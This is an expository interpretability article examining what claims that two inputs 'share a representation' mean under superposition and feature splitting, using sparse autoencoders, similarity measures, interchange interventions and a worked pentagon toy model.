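# What it means for two inputs to share a representation under superposition and feature splitting

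## What a claim of sharing says

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals. A common finding is that a model represents two inputs in the same way, such as a sentence and its translation, or a sum in digits and a sum embedded in a table. Researchers care about such findings because they suggest that the model has learned something general rather than a separate trick for each kind of text. But "in the same way" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

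A good example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, works out 36+59. They found an internal unit that becomes active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It behaves like one cell of a memorised addition table, and pushes the model towards an answer ending in 5. (Other units estimate the rough size of the sum, and the two estimates together give 95.)

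The researchers then looked at ordinary text on which the same unit fires. One passage was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The latest period began at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. Another passage was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the year comes next. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the model again has a 6 and a 9 to add. When the researchers replaced the unit with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model is adding 9 and 9.

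The claim that Haiku represents the sum and the citation with the same feature can mean different things, depending on what a feature is and how researchers find one.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the activation vector, for each token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each of a stack of layers takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. "The activation of an input" is therefore shorthand, because an input has one vector per layer and position, and a comparison between two inputs must specify which vectors are being compared. For the sum 36+59, for example, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the position of the "=" sign.

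A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. "Mentions a dog" might be one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four competing uses of the word, in which a feature is a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit.

The usual working hypothesis connects properties to directions. Suppose the model represents $n$ features, with values $z_1, \dots, z_n$ on a given input, in a layer whose activation vector $y$ has $m$ numbers. Then

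$$y = Az = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_n a_n,$$

where the column $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ is the direction of feature $i$. A feature with value zero adds nothing, and a feature with a large value pushes the activation a long way in its direction.

Superposition is the case $m < n$, in which the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. At most $m$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must overlap. A feature that is present then produces a spurious signal, called interference, along the directions of absent features. This is tolerable because most features are absent from most inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) draws on a result from signal processing: if only $k$ features are nonzero at a time and their directions are random, a number of dimensions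 of the order of $k \ln(n/k)$ is enough to recover all the values exactly. With 10,000 features and 20 of them present, that number is about 124 times a constant.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy, because overlap alone would also include networks that mix features too badly for anything to recover them. They also point out that a neuron responding to several unrelated things does not prove superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles.

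### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

In a trained language model nobody knows $A$ or $z$; researchers only see $y$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give (with letters changed to match those above), it has an encoder and a decoder:

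$$f(y) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(y) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ outputs no negative values and sets most entries to zero. Training penalises the squared error between $y$ and its reconstruction $\hat{y}$, and also penalises having many nonzero entries at once. Each entry $f_i$ is a latent, which is active on an input when $f_i(y) > 0$. The matching column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The dictionary size is the number of latents.

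The reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(y)\, d_i$, which has the same form as the sum of features above. Each $d_i$ is meant to line up with some true direction $a_i$. But a latent is only an estimate of a feature, and the estimate depends on the dictionary. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. For example, three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII, can replace a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text).

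Strictly, the unit in the addition example belongs to a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A transcoder's encoder reads the residual stream at one layer, much as an SAE's does. Its decoder is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP sublayers (the parts that process each token position separately) at that layer and all later ones. Each unit therefore has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The version for Haiku has 30 million units. Ameisen and colleagues call them "features" because, they argue, the word better captures the units' role in a computation. "Latent" seems safer, because these units too are estimates. *Circuit Tracing* warns that a replacement that matches the model's outputs may still use a different mechanism.

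### Measures of likeness

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It applies to two activation vectors or to two decoder directions.

The overlap score counts latents. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of latents active on two inputs, the score is

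$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|},$$

also known as intersection over union or Jaccard similarity. Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active latents at around a hundred per token position. Two positions with a hundred each and five in common would score 5/195, or less than 0.03. So two inputs can have several latents in common, even important ones, and still get a score near zero.

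Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs two matched sets of activations, for instance those for twenty sums in digits and for the same twenty sums in words. The recipe in *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) is to take the distance between every two items within the first set, do the same within the second, and compute the rank correlation of the two lists of distances. (Liu and colleagues use inner products instead of distances, and ordinary correlation.) Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear version, starts from the same kind of data. Put the activations of each set into the columns of a matrix, $Y_1$ or $Y_2$, subtract the set's mean activation, and form the tables of inner products $K_1 = Y_1^{\top} Y_1$ and $K_2 = Y_2^{\top} Y_2$. Then

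$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_1^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_2^2)}}.$$

RSA and CKA compare sets of inputs, so neither gives a score for a single pair, such as one sentence and its translation. Both also depend only on how the items in each set lie relative to one another. If the sums in digits occupied one subspace and the sums in words occupied an orthogonal subspace in exactly the same arrangement, RSA and CKA would both be 1, but the cosine similarity between any sum in digits and its version in words would be 0.

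Both scores can also understate sharing, at least in comparisons between two networks. Liu and colleagues show that when two networks store the same uncorrelated features along unrelated random directions, both scores fall to roughly $m/n$. Two networks that each compress the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions would score about 0.1. In their simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them had compressed their features more. This problem does not arise for two inputs at the same layer of one model, since both pass through the same $A$.

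An interchange intervention is an experiment, unlike the other measures. Run the model on a base input and on a second input, the donor (the literature mostly calls it the "source"); then run the base again, but overwrite some internal state $V$ with the value it had in the donor's run, and see what comes out. In the notation of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021):

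$$\text{IntInv}(M, \text{base}, \text{source}, V) = \text{GetVals}\big(M_{V \leftarrow \text{GetVals}(M,\, \text{source},\, V)},\ \text{base},\ V_{\text{Out}}\big).$$

The state $V$ can be a whole activation vector or just the part of one that lies in a chosen subspace, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, the experimenter replaces $y_{\text{base}}$ with $y_{\text{base}} + P(y_{\text{donor}} - y_{\text{base}})$, leaving everything outside the subspace unchanged. Repeating this over many swaps gives a graded score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches that of a hypothesised algorithm given the corresponding swap. The score is always relative to a hypothesis about what the swapped part does.

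### Three readings of "share"

On the same-unit reading, two inputs share a representation if a particular unit, usually a latent, is active on both. The evidence is a record of activations, the dictionary the latent came from, and the token positions where it fired. It should also include a baseline pair of inputs that should not share the feature, because a latent that fires on nearly everything will be active on almost any two texts.

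The overlapping-geometry reading does not use a dictionary. It requires the two activations to share a component along some direction or in some subspace. The evidence is cosine similarity, or RSA or CKA if the claim is about how whole sets of inputs are arranged. A baseline is just as necessary here, because activations can share a large component unrelated to the property in question.

A claim of sharing can also mean that the two inputs' activations have interchangeable effects, so that replacing one activation, or the relevant part of it, with the other does not disturb the computation of interest. Only an intervention can establish this. The experimenter has to name the computation beforehand, predict the output after the swap, and check that swapping in an activation from an unrelated input does not produce the same result.

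None of these implies another. The same latent can be active on two inputs whose activations have a cosine similarity of only 1/50. This is their similarity if, for example, each activation contains the latent's direction with length 1 plus a remainder of length 7, and the remainders are at right angles to that direction and to each other. A shared latent also need not have the same effect on both inputs, because its effect depends on what else is active. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3, which it correctly evaluates as 27. The latents for "4 + 5" push the model to answer 9 by default, but when the context signals a further step, they also feed into the multiplication.

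The representations of two inputs can have high geometric overlap because the inputs activate different features whose directions interfere, or because the representations share a component that later layers never use. Inputs with high overlap can also activate different latents if the dictionary has split the feature.

Interchangeable effect can occur without either of the others. If two prompts lead to the same next word, swapping their final-layer activations will leave the answer unchanged even if the model computed it in unrelated ways. More generally, later layers may not respond to the differences between two vectors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes a feature's computational role (what it contributes downstream once the network has computed it) from its representation (the pattern of activity that carries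 it). Its example is a network that outputs whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and whether it is grammatical. Both features feed directly into an output, so their roles are equivalent, but the network need not represent them alike.

Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions between claims about a single feature. They describe six levels, from "some decoder can predict the feature from the activation" up to "the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to". They say that these levels do not form a chain of implications. For example, a decoder may read off a feature's value accurately even when the data do not determine the feature's direction.

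### Presence and degree

Saying that the same feature is present in both inputs is a weaker claim than saying that it is present to the same degree. A latent with activation 8 on one input and 0.2 on another is active on both, so it counts the same in the overlap score as a latent with activation 8 on each. Cosine similarity instead loses the overall scale of the vectors, so a vector and its tenfold multiple have a cosine similarity of 1.

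How strongly a latent is active can affect behaviour. Haiku has latents that are active when it can answer a question, and they counteract its default tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues found several of them active when Haiku named the sport that Michael Jordan plays. Some were also active, but only weakly, when Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named one he did not write. The two questions therefore share those latents by the presence standard but not by the degree standard. The weak activity still affected the response, because Haiku refused to answer once the researchers suppressed these latents strongly enough.

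### What the addition experiments support

The same-unit reading has direct support. One latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active on both the sum and the citation, and in the citation's computation Lindsey and colleagues recognised five latents from their simple arithmetic examples. But the result holds for one dictionary, and they present their examples as existence proofs, selected from the cases where the method worked. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

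A latent that is active on both inputs implies only limited geometric overlap. Whenever it is active, it adds its fixed decoder vectors to the reconstruction, so the two reconstructions share a component. The addition experiments do not compare the model's own activation vectors for the sum and the citation, or check whether they are more similar than those of a baseline pair.

Interventions show that these latents affect the model's output on both inputs. In the citation, suppressing the latent changed the predicted year, and replacing it with the one for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. On 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues found that pushing the "6 plus 9" latents below zero spread the model's answer over a range of about 5. The last digit does not always change as expected, though. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" latents on the same sum, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9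 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The researchers put a different latent into the citation's run rather than copying a state from the run on 36+59, so this is still not an interchange between the two inputs. Copying that state would not have been very informative, because both inputs call for a final 5 and a successful swap would look the same as one that did nothing. A better donor would be 39+59. If copying its ones-digit state into the citation's run changed 1995 to 1998, and copying the state from text without addition did not, then the sum and the citation would be interchangeable at that step.

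## A toy model: overlap without a common feature

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can check whether a measure of what two inputs share is correct. This is hard to check in a trained language model because nobody has a list of the features the inputs share. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. How many features the network kept, and how it arranged them, depended on how often they were active. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

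The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. In it, two inputs can have similar representations without sharing a feature, or opposite representations despite sharing one.

### Five features in two dimensions

Number the features 0 to 4, and let the direction $a_i$ of feature $i$ be the unit vector at an angle of $72i$ degrees. Write {0,2} for an input in which features 0 and 2 are active with strength 1 and the others are absent. Since $y = Az$, the inner product of two inputs' activations is

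$$y_1^\top y_2 = (Az_1)^\top (Az_2) = z_1^\top G z_2, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ of this matrix, the Gram matrix, is the inner product of directions $i$ and $j$, so $G$ lists every overlap between features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes it as the classic tool for studying interference, which arises only between features that share a subspace. In the pentagon all five share the same plane. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and the others 144, which gives

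$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because each direction has length 1, the inner product splits into two parts:

$$z_1^\top G z_2 = \sum_i z_{1,i}\, z_{2,i} \; + \; \sum_{i \neq j} z_{1,i}\, z_{2,j}\, G_{ij}.$$

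Only features active in both inputs contribute to the first sum. The second sum is interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

For the inputs {0} and {1}, the first sum is zero and the second is $G_{01} = 0.309$. Both activations have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.31, although the inputs have no feature in common.

The inputs {0,2} and {0,3} do share feature 0, so the first sum is 1. The interference is $G_{03} + G_{20} + G_{23} = -0.809 - 0.809 + 0.309 = -1.309$, which brings the total to −0.309. Each activation has squared length $1 + 1 - 2(0.809) = 0.382$, so the cosine is −0.309/0.382, or −0.81. The inputs have half their active features in common, but their activations point about 144° apart.

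The inputs {0,2} and {1} share no features, yet their representations have a cosine of 1. Directions 0 and 2 lie symmetrically on either side of direction 1, so their sum points exactly along it: $a_0 + a_2 = 0.62\, a_1$.

| Inputs | Features in common | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| {0} and {1} | none | 0.31 |
| {0,1} and {0,4} | feature 0 | 0.31 |
| {0} and {2} | none | −0.81 |
| {0,2} and {0,3} | feature 0 | −0.81 |
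| {0,2} and {1} | none | 1.00 |

No threshold on the cosine separates the pairs that share a feature from the pairs that don't.

### Reading the features back

The simplest way to find out which features are active is to take the inner product of the activation with each feature's direction. The five readings are the entries of $A^\top y = Gz$. For the input {0} they are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network that Elhage and colleagues trained adds a learned bias to these readings and sets any negative result to zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove all four false readings, but it would also shrink the true one from 1 to 0.69. So the layer can store five features in two dimensions and still recover them, as long as only one is active.

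For {0,2} the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. The strongest belongs to feature 1, which is absent. The two present features have readings of only 0.19, so any bias large enough to suppress feature 1 would suppress them too.

No decoder can distinguish {0,2} from feature 1 alone at strength 0.62, because both produce the same activation. Shi and colleagues make the general point that no decoder can separate two inputs with the same activation. In their example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart, and when all three are equally active, their sum is zero, the same as for an empty input. If features could only be fully on or fully off, a lookup table could recognise {0,2}, since no single feature at full strength has an activation of length 0.62.

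The inputs {0,2} and {0,3} share feature 0, because the experimenter put it in both, but nothing downstream could recover it from their activations. The network tolerates this because such inputs are rare. If each feature is active independently on 10% of inputs, two or more are active on only about 8%. Some of those combinations can still be read correctly. In {0,1}, the two neighbours reinforce each other, so both read 1.31 and all the other readings are negative.

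The inputs {0,1} and {0,4} share feature 0, and its readout is 1.31 in both, so the storage has not failed. Their cosine is still 0.31, the same as for {0} and {1}, which share no feature.

### Fifty features in a thousand dimensions

Features are far more crowded in two dimensions than in any layer of a language model. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so any two features can interfere much less in a wide layer. Does that make cosine similarity reliable?

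Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and stores 10,000 features along random unit directions, with 50 of them active on each input, all at strength 1. The width needed to recover the features is on the order of $k \ln(n/k)$, which is about 265 here. A width of 1,000 should therefore be enough for a decoder that uses sparsity, unless the constant factor is large.

Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have an average inner product of zero and a typical one of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. (The largest overlap in a big collection is bigger. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, put it at the order of $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ for random directions in $d$ dimensions, which here would be about 0.08 times a constant.)

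If two inputs share $s$ features, the first sum in the inner product is $s$. The interference sum has roughly 2,500 terms of random sign, so its typical size is $\sqrt{2500} \times 0.032 \approx 1.6$. Each activation has a length of about $\sqrt{50}$, so dividing by both lengths means dividing by 50:

$$\cos(y_1, y_2) \approx \frac{s}{50} \pm 0.03.$$

Five shared features give a cosine of about 0.10, three times the noise, but one shared feature gives only 0.02, which is less than the noise. If a researcher counted any cosine above 0.063 (two standard deviations) as sharing, about 2% of unrelated pairs would pass, and only about 9% of pairs that share one feature would. With these numbers, a researcher cannot detect a single shared feature from the cosine of one pair.

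A shared feature would be easier to detect if fewer features were active. The noise is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ however many features are active, whereas one shared feature out of $k$ adds $1/k$. At 1,000 dimensions, one shared feature adds more than two standard deviations only when fewer than about 16 are active. Averaging over 400 pairs with otherwise unrelated content would also make a mean difference of 0.02 easy to see, but this would only show that pairs of that kind tend to share something, not which pairs do or which feature they share.

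In this example, each feature is either active at full strength or absent, so two inputs either share it or don't. The cosine is still graded because it adds up contributions from all the features. A score of 0.10 could come from five shared features at strength 1. If strengths could vary, it could also come from a single shared feature at strength 2.3 in both inputs, with all other active features at strength 1. So a graded score is not evidence that any one feature is partly shared.

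Reading along one feature's direction works much better than taking the cosine. The reading is about 1 if the feature is present and about 0 if it is absent, with noise of $\sqrt{50/1000} \approx 0.22$. If the researcher counts any reading above 0.5 as "present", a feature that is in both inputs is detected in both about 98% of the time, while a feature that is in neither is wrongly detected in both about once in 6,000 pairs. The reading works better because it tests for only one feature, so it picks up interference from 50 features along one direction, while the cosine picks up interference from 2,500 pairs of features.

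This only works for a feature named in advance. An absent feature reads above 0.5 about 1.3% of the time, so checking all 10,000 features this way would produce around 125 false positives alongside the 50 active features. Listing all the active features requires a decoder that looks for the few features that jointly explain the activation. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can work with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

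### When the comparison is between two networks

Most of the theory on superposition and similarity concerns a different comparison, in which two networks process the same inputs. The fall of RSA and CKA to about $m/n$, which Liu and colleagues derived for such pairs, follows from a theorem about Gram matrices. If one network has $Y_a = A_a Z$ and the other $Y_b = A_b Z$, and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, then over many inputs

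$$\text{RSA} \approx \text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{a,ij}\, G_{b,ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{a,ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{b,ij}^2}}, \qquad G_a = A_a^\top A_a, \quad G_b = A_b^\top A_b.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of entries. The feature values $Z$ no longer appear, so among networks with the same features, the score depends only on how each network arranges them. With random directions, the numerator averages $m^2 n$ and the denominator is about $mn(m+n)$ (in the same units), so the fraction is about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

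Two networks can store the same features in the same shape and still score zero, as if they had nothing in common. Suppose one network places the five features around the pentagon in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and another places them in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Neighbours in the first network are then not neighbours in the second. Multiplying each row of $G_a$ entry by entry with the same row of $G_b$ and adding the products gives $1 - 4(0.309 \times 0.809) = 0$, so the score is zero.

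This is also how pairs with partial overlap could outscore pairs with identical content in the simulations. Liu and colleagues fixed one network's width at three times $k \ln(n/k)$ and varied the other's. The partially overlapping pairs scored higher when the second network of the identical pair was the narrower one.

The formula $z_1^\top G z_2$ still applies to two inputs in one layer because it describes a single network, but much of the rest does not, because there is only one Gram matrix. With random directions, the interference averages to zero, so it makes the cosine noisy without systematically lowering it. The ranking can still be wrong, as when {0,2} is closer to {1} than to {0,3}, but the cause is interference on those particular inputs, not a difference in compression.

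The theorem becomes relevant again when we compare two layers of one model, since each layer has its own directions. It could also matter within a layer if the model had one set of features for sums in digits and a separate, parallel set for sums in words. The two sets would then have different Gram matrices, much like two networks.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing recovered features instead of raw activations. They trained SAEs on simulated activations from two networks and used one network's latents to predict the other's activations. When they gave the SAEs the true features during training, the score stayed near 1 as long as the layer was wide enough for the features to be recovered. SAEs that saw only activations scored somewhat lower, but still much higher than the raw comparison. However, these SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, which nobody could arrange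 for a real model.

They also tested DINO and CLIP, two models trained on images, and found that in most layers, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than raw activations did. This evidence is weaker because the two models' SAEs were trained jointly, with a loss that already favoured latents of one model that could reconstruct the other's activations. Some of the improvement may come from that loss.

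Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, reached a similar conclusion using a score that pairs up individual neurons. They trained toy networks on 64 features from different random starting points. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the score for networks of 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for networks of 8, where the two networks had few features in common. They used untrained SAEs as a baseline to check that a larger and sparser set of units does not raise the score by itself. Two inputs in one layer have no neurons to pair up, so again only the general lesson applies, which is that claims about features should be tested by comparing features.

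### A latent that points the right way and never fires

Comparing latents is an improvement only if the latents track the features. Researchers often test this in toy models by checking for a decoder direction with high cosine similarity to the true feature direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests what that check misses. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if a decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

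The better of two SAEs recovered all 22 features by this standard. But two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired in 500 samples where the feature was present, so removing them from the reconstruction changed nothing. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of 18 recovered features had the same problem.

The toy network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for the line they share. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so this one fired whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. The matching counted both features as recovered because it ignored the sign.

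"No causal effect" is only partly correct, because when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which its own encoder would never produce, the output for feature 8 rose strongly while the others barely changed. The latent's direction could therefore be used to steer the network but not to detect the feature. If two inputs both contained feature 8, the matched latent would be active on neither, so the overlap score would miss the feature they share.

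The figure in Bal's abstract, that up to 77% of recovered features are inert, needs some care. It comes from an earlier run in which the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features, but he identifies only one of those 17, feature 20, as passing the 0.90 standard. In the later run, the figure is 9% for the good SAE and 17% for the degraded one. Opposite pairs account for all five cases, and a match that kept the sign would have rejected them all. The audit is a single author's work on toy models, with a small test on GPT-2 in which one of seven matched latents never fired. Still, its advice to keep the sign and check that the latent fires when the feature is present seems sound.

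### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore on similarity

Philosophers had a related argument well before sparse autoencoders. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space whose axes are the activity levels of neurons, and that two people's concepts are more similar the closer their positions are. This view is attractive because it allows two people with different beliefs about dogs to have similar concepts, even if they never mean exactly the same thing by "dog".

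Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, accept that sameness of meaning is problematic, because it may depend on a distinction they reject between truths of meaning and truths of fact. But they doubt that similarity can replace it. Their objection, which they had pressed against Churchland for some years, is that closeness is only defined within one space. Ann's concept of a dog can be close to Ben's only if their spaces have the same axes. If the axes are the same because they stand for the same properties, then similarity of meaning presupposes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to replace.

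The cognitive scientists Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied with an experiment. They trained small networks to classify colours, with different ways of encoding the input and different numbers of hidden neurons, so that the networks had no axes in common. For each network they measured the distance between its activations for each pair of colours, and they found that these distances were highly correlated across networks. Networks can therefore arrange their activations similarly even if nobody has matched their neurons.

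This is essentially RSA. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) later introduced the method to neuroscience for a similar reason. It is hard to say which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording.

The reply rebuts the claim that similarity requires common axes, but it may not remove all need for identity. A pentagon turned by one corner has the same internal distances, although every corner now stands for a different feature. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because they know which activation in each network belongs to which colour, so they rely on the same inputs where Churchland needed the same axes. The two reordered pentagons show the opposite problem, because their features are the same but their arrangements do not match at all.

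The original objection has little force within a single layer, where the activations of both inputs are values of the same neurons, computed with the same weights, and so share the same axes. Part of the objection survives, because under superposition the neurons' axes are not the features, and closeness along them may come entirely from interference, as it does for {0,2} and {1}. To show that two close inputs have common content, one has to isolate the first sum in the inner product, which multiplies the strength of feature $i$ in one input by its strength in the other. Fodor and Lepore are right that this kind of graded similarity depends on identity. Within one layer this is not a problem, provided that $y = Az$ is a good description, because feature $i$ has the same direction $a_i$ on every input. It becomes a problem in comparisons between layers, or between dictionaries that divide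 features differently, because someone then has to decide which latents count as the same.

### Baselines and a readout test

In the thousand-dimensional example, a cosine of 0.10 was clear evidence of sharing only because the cosine between unrelated pairs averages zero. That average may not be zero in a trained model, so the researcher has to measure the cosines of baseline pairs and compare the test pair's cosine with their distribution.

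The baseline pairs should have about as many active features as the test pair. If the inputs have $k_1$ and $k_2$ active features of equal strength and share $s$ of them, the expected cosine is $s/\sqrt{k_1 k_2}$. Five shared features give a cosine of 0.10 if each input has 50 active features, but 0.25 if each has 20. Two short, simple texts could therefore have a higher cosine than two long ones without sharing more features. Nobody can count a real model's active features directly, so the number of active latents has to serve as an estimate.

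The baseline should also match the test pair in the length (norm) of the activations. Cosine similarity ignores length, but a reading along a feature's direction has noise of about $\|y\|/\sqrt{m}$, which grows with length. In the thousand-dimensional example, an input with 200 active features would have an activation twice as long as one with 50, and the reading for an absent feature would exceed 0.5 about 13% of the time instead of 1.3%. An unusually short activation can also be a warning. The two features in {0,2} largely cancel, so the activation has length 0.62 instead of the 1.41 that two features at right angles would give.

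If the claim is about a particular feature, the researcher should also read that feature off both inputs. The threshold should come from other inputs known to contain or lack the feature. Some of those that lack it should contain features with nearby directions, since these produce the largest false readings (like the 0.62 for the absent feature 1). If the two inputs share another feature that overlaps with the named direction, it will raise both readings, so they are not independent evidence.

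A low reading is harder to interpret. Feature 0 reads only 0.19 in {0,2}, although it is present. A low reading therefore means that this test cannot recover the feature from the activation, but the input may still contain it. In a trained model, the test also depends on reading along the right direction. That direction is usually estimated from a dictionary, so the result depends on how well the dictionary divides up the features.

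## Blue squares and blue circles: the effect of dictionary size

Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same activations into different latents, so which latents two inputs share can depend on the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents a colour (red, green or blue) and a shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

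In the six-latent dictionary, a blue square activates "blue" and "square", and a blue circle activates "blue" and "circle". Of the three latents active on at least one of these inputs, only "blue" is active on both, so the overlap score is 1/3. In the nine-latent dictionary, each input activates a single latent of its own, so the score is 0.

The network's activations are the same in both cases. Suppose each property has a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and write $b$, $s$ and $c$ for blue, square and circle. The activations are then $b+s$ and $b+c$, and

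$$\cos(b+s,\; b+c) = \frac{(b+s)\cdot(b+c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The decoder directions of the two combination latents are these same vectors scaled to length 1, so their cosine similarity is also 1/2. The geometry of the nine-latent dictionary still reflects the shared color, but the overlap score does not measure it, so a blue square scores no higher with a blue circle than with a red circle.

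Blue is fully present in both inputs, so the fall from 1/3 to 0 doesn't mean that they share it only to some degree. The number fell because the way of counting changed.

### Why training favours the nine latents

Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The six-latent dictionary needs two active latents per input, while the nine-latent dictionary needs one.

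Many SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents, because the sum is easier to minimise by gradient descent. The nine-latent dictionary still gets the lower penalty. With decoder directions of length 1, the six-latent dictionary reconstructs $b+s$ with two activations of 1, which sum to 2, while the nine-latent dictionary uses a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

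This advantage is smaller if strengths vary. If blue had strength 2 and square strength 1, the "blue square" latent would leave a squared error of 0.5, while the six-latent dictionary would still be exact. The nine latents would then have the lower loss only if the sparsity penalty were large enough. Combined latents also require a larger dictionary, since 20 colours and 20 shapes need 40 separate latents but 400 combined ones. This is why this kind of composition is mainly a problem in large dictionaries.

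Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described feature splitting, including the base64 example, in 2023. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a model's "true features". On that view, each latent in a larger dictionary should either refine latents in a smaller one or capture something the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this with two methods, SAE stitching and meta-SAEs.

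### SAE stitching

Stitching moves latents between two dictionaries for the same layer and measures how the reconstruction changes. Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each pair of sizes, the procedure is:

1. For every latent in the larger dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller one.
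2. If this is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
3. If it is above 0.7, call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it would represent the same information twice, so link it to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembles, and swap each connected group as a whole.

They chose 0.7 after adding latents one at a time. Those below the threshold tended to reduce the reconstruction error, and those above it tended to increase it. (For two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the dividing line was 0.4.)

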